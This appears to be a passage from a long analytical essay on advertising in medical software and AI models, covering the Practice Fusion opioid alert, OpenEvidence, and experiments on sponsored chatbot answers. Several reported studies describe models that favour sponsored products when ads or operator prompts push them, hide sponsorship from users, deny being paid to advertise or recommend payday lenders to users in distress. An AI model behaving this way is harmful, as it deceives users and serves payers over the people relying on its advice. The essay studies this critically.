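Honest advertisements would be the hardest to ban under US law. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, but to ban truthful advertising, a government must show that the ban directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Public Citizen argues mainly that drug advertising is inherently misleading, which does not apply to a card that presents the evidence as fairly as a cardiologist would. Its second argument, which is more relevant to the heart patient, is that even without deception, a ban would protect the integrity of the relationship between patients and the people who prescribe for them.

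### Whether doctors can see through it

European law lets companies advertise to doctors but shields patients, which makes sense only if doctors can resist the advertising. Ziegelstein recounts that thirty years ago an article in *The Lancet* drew attention to a medical advertising firm's boast that its work went straight to the hippocampus, which the firm called the "prescription-writing center of the brain". A correspondent complained that the journal was lending credibility to the idea that doctors are so easily swayed. Ziegelstein, himself a doctor, suspects that they are more easily swayed than they think, and quotes an article describing a widespread belief in the profession that medical training makes doctors resistant. He has an interest in the matter, because he writes for EBSCO, which sells a competitor to the advertising-funded tools he criticises.

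Experiments have found that patients' requests can affect what doctors prescribe. In a 2005 study that Public Citizen describes, researchers sent actors to family doctors and general internists with symptoms of major depression or of adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to stress. Some actors mentioned an advertisement and asked for the drug by brand, some asked for anything that might help, and some made no request. Actors who made either kind of request were significantly more likely to receive a diagnosis and an antidepressant. Because the researchers had scripted the requests, differences between the patients are unlikely to explain the result. Two video-based experiments published in 2014 found that patients who asked for the painkillers oxycodone or celecoxib by name were more likely to get them, although other treatments carried less risk of complications.

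Doctors often prescribe a drug that a patient requests despite their own doubts about it. A 2020 review found that they granted between 39% and 77% of requests for a particular drug and regarded nearly half of the resulting prescriptions as potentially inappropriate. This weakens one defence of the heart patient's card, that a cardiologist decides whether to prescribe the drug. His cardiologist prescribed well, but another doctor might have prescribed the same injection mainly to avoid an argument.

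Other figures need more caution. In a 2003 study that Public Citizen cites, patients who asked for a drug they had seen advertised were nearly 17 times more likely to get a prescription. People who ask for a drug are presumably more likely to have the condition it treats, so the request itself cannot explain the whole difference. A 2008 study had a better comparison, because Canadians see American television even though Canada restricts such advertising. It covered three drugs, and the American advertisements were associated with increased Canadian use of one of them, the bowel treatment Zelnorm. Regulators in both countries later took Zelnorm off the market over heart risks.

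The effects of gifts and payments to doctors are harder to study than those of patients' requests because companies choose which doctors to take to lunch. They have good reason to pick doctors who already like the drug or who see many patients who might need it. If those doctors then write more prescriptions, the lunch may have influenced them, or they may have been going to prescribe more anyway. Comparing the same doctor before and after the lunch only partly solves this problem, since a sales representative may visit just as a doctor is becoming interested in the drug. Only an experiment that assigned lunches at random could separate the two explanations, and drug companies have little incentive to publish one. Even then, the average effect would be a poor guide to how lunches influence any one doctor.

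Sellers do seem to believe that they can influence doctors. One of them agreed to pay nearly a million dollars for a single prompt.

### The alert that an opioid company paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made patient records software. The software also produced clinical decision support alerts, which are prompts that appear while a doctor is dealing with a patient and suggest something the doctor might otherwise miss. Doctors had good reason to take the alerts seriously, because the alerts came from the same system as the patient's history and passed for neutral medical guidance.

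According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion asked a major opioid company, which the department did not name, for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain that would get doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion promoted the alert as an investment that would pay for itself through extra prescriptions.

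According to the department, drug companies helped choose the medical guidelines behind such alerts, set the criteria that decided when a doctor would see them, and in some cases drafted the wording. The criteria may matter most, because a pain alert that appears for anyone who mentions a sore back would reach far more patients than one reserved for people with cancer. A doctor who sees only the alert cannot tell that a marketing team set its criteria.

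The alerts did not always follow accepted medical standards. Between 2014 and 2019, doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped design, though the department did not estimate how many they would have written without them.

In 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. About $26 million of this was in criminal penalties, consisting of a $25.4 million fine and the forfeiture of nearly $1 million in proceeds. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims over the opioid alert and thirteen other sponsored alerts. It also settled an unrelated allegation that the company had obtained government certification for its software under false pretences, so the $145 million overstates what the alerts cost it. Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme, but the civil claims about the other thirteen alerts remained allegations.

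Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with two felonies, violating the Anti-Kickback Statute and conspiring to violate it. The Department of Justice called it the first criminal case against a maker of records software. Prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution on several conditions, including that the company publish documents about its conduct and hire an independent organisation to review any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. Sponsored alerts could therefore continue if that organisation approved them.

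The opioid alert fails the honest-advertisement test because it posed as impartial guidance and promoted drugs that prosecutors described as highly addictive. Critics of honest advertising should therefore be careful about relying on this well-known case. The kickback charges are still relevant to them, because the charges concerned payment for prescriptions and did not depend on the alert being false. Even if the alert had named its sponsor and followed the guidelines, Practice Fusion's loyalty would have been divided, because it would still have taken a seller's money to steer the advice that doctors gave their patients.

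### OpenEvidence and the five-second wait

OpenEvidence, introduced in 2024, is a free AI tool funded partly by advertising. It answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature and links to the research behind each answer. Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* lists the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network and the Cochrane reviews among the tool's sources.

Clinicians have taken up OpenEvidence very quickly. A study published in *JAMA* in October 2026 found that its monthly users grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), which summarises the study, reports that 952,008 verified US clinicians, 556,200 of them doctors, sent about 271 million questions. Doctors within ten years of graduation used it most relative to their share of the workforce. Three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence,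 and the study did not check whether the answers were right or improved care.

About a third of doctors' questions concerned treatment and management, the topics on which a drug company would most want to advertise. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) puts diagnosis at only 13.9% of queries. Clinicians also often asked about fields other than their own. The share of such questions ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine, where doctors treat almost everything. A cardiologist who asks about a skin condition is less able to judge the answer than a dermatologist would be, so doctors partly face the same credence-goods problem as patients.

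The Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, says that OpenEvidence users see advertisements, many from drug companies, during the five seconds or so that the AI takes to reply. OpenEvidence said that it shows advertisements on 5% of doctors' questions. It also reported 30 million questions and consultations in May 2026, so if the 5% applied to all of them, doctors saw advertisements about 1.5 million times that month. EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence doubles in value as AI heats up physicians’ medical search* adds that medical device makers also advertise there, and that the advertisements appear beside relevant content.

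OpenEvidence (2024) says that the systems that produce its answers are "fully unconnected" to those that display advertisements. It promises that advertisers will never influence the content and that advertisements will be clearly marked. If this is accurate, the arrangement is much like ChatGPT's display advertisements. The separation is important because drug advertisements can sway AI models that are able to read them, as the test reported by Shryock showed.

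The accompanying policy, last updated in August 2024, is looser than the promise. It allows "contextual advertising" and "native advertisements", a format that Susser and colleagues singled out because it imitates the content around it. The policy makes advertisers responsible for the accuracy and objectivity of their own material, and lets the company change the rules at any time. Contextual advertisements also have to be matched to something, such as the subject of the question, so the advertising and answer systems may not be fully separate, even if advertisers have no influence on the answers. Outsiders would need to test the answers to know whether advertisers influence them.

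Doctors first downloaded OpenEvidence themselves, without asking their employers. Executives at Mount Sinai, a health system in New York, learned in 2025 that a third of their 9,000 doctors already used it regularly. Hospitals have since started to adopt it officially. Mount Sinai announced in March 2026 that it would link to the tool from patients' records, without giving the company access to patient data. The University of Texas Medical Branch, or UTMB (2026), launched a version built into its own records system the same month.

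Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* that the company extended the offer to every hospital and practice in the country on 3 December 2026. The tool has no licence fee and can use information from individual patients' records, such as several years of blood pressure readings. Pennic (2026) notes in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment* that, six months after launch, over 60% of queries at the Cedars-Sinai hospitals drew on patients' records. He does not say whether the new service carries advertisements. Hospitals should find out before they sign, because an assistant they supply to their own staff is an institutional deployment, and they would have to answer for whatever appears in it.

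### The same moment, a different purchase

With both Practice Fusion's alert and OpenEvidence's advertisements, a drug company pays to reach a doctor while she is deciding how to treat a patient, through software she consults for medical reasons. The US attorney in Vermont accused Practice Fusion of letting the opioid company put its "thumb on the scale" at that moment. Patients don't see these messages. The heart patient could read the label on his own card, but he can't see what his cardiologist was shown while she waited for an answer about him.

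Advertising to doctors in this way is also becoming more precisely targeted. *Doceree ties CTV and LinkedIn ads to 6 million verified physician IDs* (Rijo, 2026) describes a company that uses signals from 185 integrations with health-record systems to trigger drug companies' bids for advertising space. The doctor may then see the advertisement outside the consulting room, on a television or on LinkedIn.

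The opioid company bought influence over the guidance itself, including when it appeared, without doctors' knowledge, whereas OpenEvidence's advertisers buy a labelled space beside the guidance. If OpenEvidence's description is accurate, a doctor who ignores every advertisement gets the same answer as she would on a service without any. Doctors using Practice Fusion could not avoid the sponsor's influence on the pain alert in this way. Drug companies may lawfully advertise to doctors, and this section does not accuse OpenEvidence of taking kickbacks.

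OpenEvidence therefore does not have divided loyalty in the full sense, provided that the separation holds. Its advertisers pay to influence the doctor, not the tool's advice. But the doctor is also an adviser, and her patient relies on her. She benefits too, because advertisers help to pay for a tool that she would otherwise have to buy or do without. This is only loosely like the sponsored lunch. She keeps the tool whether or not she prescribes the advertiser's drug, and she never has to face a sales representative who bought her a meal, so any sense of obligation is likely to be faint. Advertisers mostly gain her attention at a useful moment, and a survey reported in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* suggests why they want it. In that survey, 12% of clinicians said that AI influenced their clinical decisions significantly, and another 61%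 said that it did so to some degree.

A company that depends on drug makers for its income also has a reason not to upset them, however its software is built. It could be a little slow to include an unflattering trial of a big advertiser's drug in its answers, as in the case of the hospital whose sponsor paid for two nurses. Nobody has shown that this has happened at OpenEvidence. The *Miami Herald* reports that studies, including one from the Mayo Clinic, found its answers generally accurate and based on evidence. That counts in its favour, but general accuracy would not reveal a slight preference between two defensible drugs.

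### The precedent of medical journals

Medical journals have carried drug advertisements for generations, and few doctors think this makes the research in them worthless. If a cardiologist can skip a full-page advertisement for a cholesterol drug on her way to a trial report, it is fair to ask why she can't be trusted to ignore a five-second one on a screen.

Much of this is right. The journals show that a publication can take drug companies' money and still print findings those companies dislike, at least when its editors are independent of the sales department. They also show that doctors can cope with advertising they recognise as advertising. If OpenEvidence's advertisements are corrupting simply because drug companies pay for them, then so are the journals' advertisements, as some critics believe. Ziegelstein cites a twenty-year-old article that called journal advertisements unreliable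 because they teach doctors to prescribe the newest and most expensive drugs.

But the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations Ziegelstein quotes, treats it as bad practice to sell an advertisement meant to sit next to editorial content on the same product. A journal may run an advertisement for the cholesterol injection, but it should not sell the maker the page facing a trial of that injection. A reader who has just finished reading about the trial is still forming a view of the drug, so the maker would be buying an advantage even if its message were truthful. Ziegelstein says that certain AI tools for doctors now do what this rule prohibits.

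In print, the rule is fairly easy to keep because everyone sees the same pages and an editor can check them before publication. An AI tool writes each answer on demand and can choose an advertisement to match the question, so no editor has seen the two together. A doctor using OpenEvidence may also write the prescription within minutes, whereas a journal reader may not see a suitable patient for months and may have read about other drugs by then.

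Doctors have to keep up their training, and OpenEvidence lets them earn continuing education credits for questions they ask at work. According to the *JAMA* commentary that Ziegelstein discusses, advertising now appears in such tools alongside material that counts towards these credits. Medicine had tried to keep drug companies' money out of doctors' education, and that money may be coming back as payment for advertising space.

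The precedent therefore covers only some of OpenEvidence's advertising. If a doctor asks about a rash and sees an advertisement for an asthma inhaler, she is in much the same position as a journal reader. If she asks which blood thinner to give an elderly patient and sees an advertisement for one of the candidates, the editors' own standard counts against it, even if the advertisement is accurate and the answer below it is impartial. In a commentary that Populer summarises, Nina Singh and Michelle Mello accept that advertising gives clinicians access when their employers don't subscribe to a paid service, but they want strict limits on matching advertisements to specific queries. Such limits would reduce OpenEvidence's revenue, because a blood-thinner maker will presumably pay more to reach a doctor who is choosing a blood thinner than one who is asking about a rash.

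## Influence that people do not notice: the experiments

The usual defence of labelled advertising, whether in a medical journal or in OpenEvidence, is that readers can discount it, meaning that they trust a message less because they know somebody paid for it. Car buyers routinely do this when a dealer praises a car, and the dealer's commission does little harm as long as buyers discount the praise by about the right amount.

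The heart patient has a harder job when he uses his hospital's assistant. He has to notice the paid message and work out whether it affected only the card or also the answer above it. He then needs some idea of how much it could have changed the answer, because too much suspicion can also hurt him. If he dismisses a sound recommendation because a drug company's card appeared below it, he may go without a drug he needs.

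Since 2024, researchers have tested several parts of this in people and in AI models. They studied models because a model that reads an advertisement before answering also has to discount it.

### Whether people notice

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that looked much like ChatGPT and wove products into its replies. They told 179 American adults that the study was about the chatbot's personality and had them write stories, plan meals, draft cover letters and then chat freely. One group used an ordinary chatbot. A second got replies containing unlabelled advertisements, which the system matched to the conversation and to its inferred profile of the user. A third got the same kind of replies with a blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner, which opened a list of the advertised products.

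About half of the people shown the link said they had not noticed it, and only four clicked on it. Depending on the version of the chatbot, between two thirds and seven eighths of those who received advertisements noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer realised that these were advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn mentioned and assumed that the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' web links for references. That mistake could be harmful in medicine, where a link to a source is one of the few ways a reader can check an answer.

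More surprisingly, among people using GPT-4o, the better of the two models in the study, those who got hidden advertisements rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful than those who got none. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), a later article for the general public, adds that some participants found the replies with advertising friendlier. Adding the label lowered the ratings of the GPT-4o version. So people did discount to some extent, but they gave the whole chatbot a lower rating, including the parts of its answers that no advertiser had influenced.

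Around 18 participants questioned the chatbot about the advertising or asked it to stop, far more than clicked on the link. One of them complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. If people look for disclosure by asking, a label is not enough, and the chatbot also has to answer truthfully. A hospital's assistant would need to be able to tell the heart patient who had paid for what.

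This was a small study. The researchers split participants between two models and three kinds of reply, which left about 30 people in each group. They also relied heavily on what participants said about themselves, and both models are now old. The chatbot advertised in every reply where the product was even remotely relevant, nearly eight times in an average conversation. A commercial service would probably advertise less often, which might make the ads even harder to notice.

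### What a warning changes

A better test of discounting is what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent eBook readers to pick, from a real catalogue, a book that they would then receive. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest, and someone choosing blindly would have picked one about 20% of the time.

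Some participants used a search engine that moved sponsored books up the results. Others talked to one of five recent AI models, whose instructions about the sponsored books varied. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any products and, if so, which. They scored each person by the share of the products they named that were sponsored, and gave a zero to anyone who had noticed no bias.

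| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

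Listing sponsored books first had little effect by itself. When the chatbot did this and described the books neutrally, people chose them only slightly more often than with the search engine, and the difference was not statistically significant. They chose the books much more often when the model recommended them in its own words. This is worrying for sponsored recommendations, but mildly reassuring about ChatGPT's display advertisements, which the chat model does not write. However, the neutrally described books were still part of the chatbot's list of suggestions, so the experiment did not test advertisements on a separate card below an answer.

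With the warning and labels together, the share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, but this difference was also not statistically significant. Going by the published standard errors, the true effect could be anything from no reduction to a reduction of about 12 points. Even with a 12-point reduction, the chatbot would have led more than twice as many people to a sponsored book as the search engine did.

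The labelled group also scored only 35.1% on detection, although the labels were on the screen throughout. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants did not connect a book's sponsorship with possible bias in the chatbot. On Nguyen's account of trust, we would expect a similar reaction from the heart patient, who might read the label on the card and still not question his hospital's advice. Without a label, most people did not notice any steering. Of the minority who noticed it in the openly persuasive version, most could say which books the chatbot had been pushing.

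A defender of advertising could reply that nobody was harmed. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. It fell as much in the group that had seen labels all along, another sign that those participants had not taken in the labels. Most participants in every group took the dollar, but the large majority of those who had kept their book still kept it after learning about the sponsors.

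That is fair for books, because a reader will know by the third chapter whether she likes hers. But the heart patient may never learn whether his injection was the right one, so his satisfaction tells us much less. It is also hard to say what effect the difference in stakes has. People may be more careful about a drug than about a free book, or they may rely more on the assistant because they feel unable to judge for themselves.

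### When the model reads the advertisement

ChatGPT's model does not normally see the cards below its answers, but an assistant that reads web pages can come across advertisements there. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, studied the effect of such advertisements. Their study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, found that the share of answers choosing the advertised drug rose from 35% to 47.6%, the figures cited earlier from Shryock.

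The researchers used a paired test, asking the same questions with and without promotional material to see whether the answers changed. Doctors wrote 33 clinical cases, and 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered them. In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient. Sometimes it received only the case, and sometimes a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement came immediately before the case. The advertisement described the product but did not ask the model to recommend it. The team analysed 258,559 responses, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

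The effect differed greatly between developers. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), a summary for French-speaking doctors, reports that the advertisement increased how often models chose the advertised drug by more than 20 percentage points in the three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models. It had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models in the test. In four combinations of model and case, the model never chose the drug without the advertisement and always chose it with the advertisement. Two models did this with dapagliflozin, a heart failure drug.

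These figures show why discounting would be difficult even for a reader who knew that the model had seen an advertisement. If advertisements only ever pushed the models towards the advertised drug, about a quarter of the answers that recommended it (12.6 out of every 47.6) did so because of the advertisement. A reader cannot tell from a single answer whether it is one of them. The right discount also depends on the model, and few patients know which model their hospital's app uses. The discount would be close to zero for the newest Claude models and probably well over a quarter for Gemini.

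The answers gave readers little sign of the advertisement's influence. When the models explained their choices freely in a subset of cases, only 29.9% of the explanations mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Explanations that favoured the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims on average, compared with 19.4% in other answers. The models expressed the same confidence whether or not they favoured the advertised drug. A reader would therefore often see the advertiser's arguments presented as the assistant's own reasoning.

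The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. Shryock reports that the shift often took place among treatments that were all clinically appropriate. This is good news for safety, but a doctor who reviewed the answers one at a time would pass nearly all of them. A hospital would have to run its own paired test to find the influence, because it is visible only across many answers.

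The set-up differed from real use in important ways. The researchers put a single advertisement directly into the question and asked one question per conversation. On a real web page, an assistant might find advertisements for several rival drugs, or a good deal of independent evidence, and either could weaken the effect. The researchers did not test specialised medical tools such as OpenEvidence. They used the model versions available in February 2026, and the developers have since released newer ones. The results for Claude suggest that developers can build models that resist such advertisements, but each new model would need testing.

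### When the operator asks for a preference

In the Mount Sinai study the advertisement only described a drug, but an operator can also tell the model what to favour. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the models favour airlines the researchers had picked at random for each trial. The user asked for help choosing between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost about twice as much.

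Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models were responding to an instruction from their operator, but its wording left them room to refuse, and some of them often did.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users whose jobs and circumstances suggested that they were well off, and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed poor. Users do not know that the assistant is making this adjustment, though it could be defended on the grounds that a surgeon can afford an extra $700 more easily than a cleaner can. When users had already chosen another airline, Llama-4 Maverick and Qwen-3 Next, in their reasoning modes, instead brought up the sponsored flight more often to poorer users.

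*Just Ask for a Table*, a replication from May 2026, separated the effect of the user's wealth from that of the operator's profit. The researchers told GPT-3.5 how much money the user had and what commission the site would earn. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. For this model at least, the size of the payment hardly altered the effect of an instruction to favour a sponsor, so a hospital could not count on a small sponsorship having only a small influence.

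People can discount a sponsored recommendation only if they know it is sponsored. In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, a user asked to book a specific unsponsored flight, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to say that it was sponsored 65% of the time on average and left out its price 21% of the time, though the researchers found no false statements about either flight. Claude 4.5 Opus left out the sponsorship in 98% of these cases, even though it recommended sponsored flights less often than most models and hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one requested.

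Better instructions from the operator help, but not reliably. When the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. This may be because any mention of whose interests to serve drew their attention to the sponsorship, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Users had more success in reducing sponsored recommendations. The replication covered ten models with openly available weights and two older ones from OpenAI. When the user asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then a recommendation of the cheapest acceptable one, the share of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI models. A more obvious request, that the assistant act as an independent travel adviser, was much less effective.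 It reduced the share to 20.1% in the open models and had almost no effect on a couple of them.

The table worked because flights are easy to compare, and a fare that is twice as high is hard to justify when the prices are side by side. The heart patient could ask for a table of cholesterol drugs, but he couldn't identify the cheapest acceptable one because he doesn't know which drugs are acceptable for someone with his heart and kidneys. His cardiologist could make better use of a table. Jeannot recommends that doctors ask an assistant for the alternatives and for its reasons for recommending one of them. This is sensible, but these experiments didn't test it. Both the patient and the doctor would also have to suspect a problem before they thought to ask.

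The most disturbing results concern loans. Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, where this was necessary for the user's benefit. They had a user in serious financial trouble ask each model for advice. Nine recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, while the tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, almost never did. In the replication, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials and the ten open models in 958 out of 1,000.

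*Just Ask for a Table* argues that neither educating users nor price-comparison websites can solve the problem with these loans. This is an argument rather than a finding, because the researchers tested the table only on flights. They reason that people in financial distress cannot shop around, which is plausible, although a table of interest rates might still deter some of them. Their count also needs some caution, because it came from a search for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against such loans would have counted as promoting them. They checked 30 replies and put the error below 2%, a very precise estimate from so small a sample.

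The loan results seem to contradict the Mount Sinai study, in which advertising did not clearly push models towards unsuitable drugs. The most likely explanation is that the messages came from different places. A drug advertisement placed before a case is ordinary text, whereas a system prompt carries the operator's authority. This is a guess, because the studies also used different models and subjects. If it is right, a sponsor's line in a hospital's own system prompt is a greater risk than advertisements on the web pages its assistant reads.

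These percentages are approximate because the researchers used another AI model to classify most of the replies. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that one AI judge classified 47% of the replies from the ten open models as sponsored recommendations, while another classified 71% of the same replies that way. Comparisons made with a single judge are more reliable, and the paper found that the table helped under all three judges it tested.

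### A preference that nobody paid for

All these experiments compare an answer with advertising to one without it, but a study published in *Nature Health* in October 2026 suggests that the answer without advertising may not be neutral. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports that researchers at Osaka Metropolitan University and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas gave five models more than 177,000 fictional patient cases. Each case named the disease and the active ingredient, so the model only had to pick a product. An average of 5.5 approved products contained the right ingredient.

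On average, one product took 97.5% of the first choices, usually a brand-name drug that was prominent in Google searches and had its own Wikipedia page. The models largely chose the same products, so asking a second assistant would not have exposed the preference. The researchers estimated that replacing the real mix of prescriptions with the models' choices would have added $55.6 million a year to pharmacies' costs, making them roughly eleven times as high. Telling the models to prefer cheaper or generic products helped somewhat, but their choices were still concentrated on a few products.

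The title of Wanjek's article attributes the preference for original brands to marketing, which the evidence does not establish. The original brand of a drug has usually been on sale the longest, and doctors, journalists and patients have all written about it, so a model could learn to prefer it from that text without an advertiser's involvement. As far as the study shows, nobody paid for these recommendations, so there is no sponsor to disclose and people cannot discount the recommendations on that basis.

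This makes the paired test harder to interpret. If an assistant already recommends a brand 97.5% of the time, an advertisement for that brand can hardly raise the figure, and the test will show almost no effect. An advertisement for a cheap generic might show a large effect and still improve the advice. A paired test measures only how much an advertisement changes the answers, so someone who knows medicine has to judge whether the original answers were good.

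### From the answer to the prescription

Patients like the heart patient cannot prescribe for themselves, so their doctors might filter out any slant in an assistant's advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Directional AI Advice*, at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. Their trial involved no advertising. For a month in the summer of 2025, they offered a medical chatbot to randomly chosen patients who were booking an appointment, typically about a day before they saw the doctor. They then compared these patients' treatment with that of the same doctors' other patients, who were not offered the chatbot, across more than 10,000 visits.

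The chatbot's advice strongly favored diagnostic tests over medicines. It attached warnings to about 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and around 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without reservation in 94.5% of its mentions of them. Patients seldom raised either subject. They mentioned medicines in 11.4% of their messages, while the chatbot discussed them in 58.9% of its replies. Chen and colleagues attribute this preference to developers' fear of legal liability, since a developer could be sued over a harmful drug recommendation but would bear none of the cost of an unnecessary test.

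Treatment moved in the same direction as the advice, so doctors did not filter it out. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share that included a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. These averages cover everyone who was offered the chatbot, but only 17% used it. If the offer made no difference to the rest, prescriptions fell by about 27 points among users and testing rose by about 16 points. The changes came mainly from doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, a trait most people would consider a virtue.

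The chatbot also displayed a prominent reminder that it was no substitute for professional advice and that patients should follow their doctor's recommendations. Patients who had received the offer, whether or not they took it up, still reported being less inclined to follow their doctor's advice, though the survey was small. This is another case in which an on-screen notice did not cancel the influence of the advice beneath it, although the notice was a disclaimer rather than a sponsorship label.

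The trial compared a slanted chatbot with no chatbot rather than with a neutral one, which is an important weakness in its evidence about slanted advice. Doctors in Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, so any source that told patients more about their illness might have led to fewer prescriptions. The changes matched the direction of the advice, so the slant is a likely cause, but the trial can't show how much of the effect was due to it. The chatbot also had unusual scope for influence, because appointments lasted about nine minutes on average and patients went straight to specialists without a family doctor to guide them.

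The experiments provide some evidence that advertisements change what a model recommends, that a model's recommendations change what people choose, and that a chatbot's advice changes what doctors prescribe. But no study named here measured the effect of paid AI advertising on real patients, and it would be a mistake to estimate that effect by multiplying the percentages together. The Sichuan chatbot urged caution about medicines in most of its conversations about them, while an advertiser would promote one product in a few. Doctors may also respond differently to a patient who is nervous about pills than to one who asks for a brand, although the earlier experiments with actors suggest that they often grant requests for a brand. Paid AI advertising is therefore likely to affect patients, but the size of the effect is unknown and could be small.

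### A sponsored homework helper

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues is the closest of these to a classroom. They set up ten models as study assistants and gave them mathematics problems that most current models can solve. The system prompt encouraged the models to promote the study services Chegg, Photomath and Brainly where this was necessary for the user's benefit. Promotion was never necessary, because the assistant could solve the problems itself.

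Every model tried to solve the problem, and none withheld an answer to send the student to a sponsor, but many added a promotion. Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned a sponsored service in 25% of its replies and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick never did. Reasoning before answering could make promotion more frequent, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rate rose from 13% to 74%. In the replication, the ten open models averaged 68%, with individual rates ranging from 1% to 100%.

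The differences between models show that a school can get AI help with algebra without the advertising. Some of the earlier rankings also reversed. Claude 4.5 Opus, which almost never recommended the payday lenders, promoted study services in a quarter of its replies, while GPT-5.1 did the opposite. A school therefore cannot assume that a model that behaves well in one kind of conversation will behave well in another.

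No pupils took part, so the experiment does not show whether a fourteen-year-old would notice the promotion, believe it or ask his parents to pay for a subscription. None of these experiments asked a model a religious question. The findings about labels may not carry over to children, because the participants in the studies by Tang and colleagues and Salvi and colleagues were volunteers who had agreed to use a chatbot briefly and could stop whenever they liked. A pupil whose teacher has set an assignment on the school's assistant can't stop. Even if he immediately recognises the mention of Chegg as paid and discounts it completely, he still has to read it to finish his homework.

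## Captive audiences: advertising to pupils

A pupil who recognises that a mention of Chegg in his homework help is a paid ad isn't deceived by it, but he can still complain that his school made him look at it.

Lawyers call people a captive audience when they can't leave or avoid a message without giving up something they need or missing something they must attend. A pupil is captive because the law requires him to be in school. A commuter on a train is captive by practical necessity, because she will lose her job if she stops turning up. A heart patient is also captive by necessity once his hospital moves his bookings and discharge instructions into its app. A café customer who dislikes the music is only inconvenienced, because he can finish his coffee and go elsewhere.

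### The passengers of Shaker Heights

American judges developed much of their thinking about captive audiences in cases about public transport. *Lehman v. City of Shaker Heights* (1974) concerned Harry Lehman, a candidate for the Ohio legislature who tried in 1970 to rent advertising space inside the cars of a city-owned railway. The city's agent refused because its contract barred political advertising, although the railway carried advertisements for cigarettes, liquor, banks and churches. Lehman argued that the refusal violated his freedom of speech, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four.

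Four of the five justices who ruled against him regarded the space as part of a commercial venture, not a forum for public debate. The city could therefore make reasonable choices about what to accept, and one of its legitimate aims was to avoid "imposing upon a captive audience". They relied on a 1932 case in which the Court had upheld a Utah law that banned cigarette advertising on billboards and streetcars but allowed it in newspapers. Passengers can't easily avoid seeing a placard in front of them, unlike newspaper readers, who choose to look.

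The fifth, William O. Douglas, went further. In 1952 he had dissented when the Court allowed a transit company to play radio programmes to its passengers, who could only listen or "sit and to try not to listen". In Lehman's case he argued that commuters had a right to be free from such intrusions, so the city could not choose to make its cars a place for spreading ideas.

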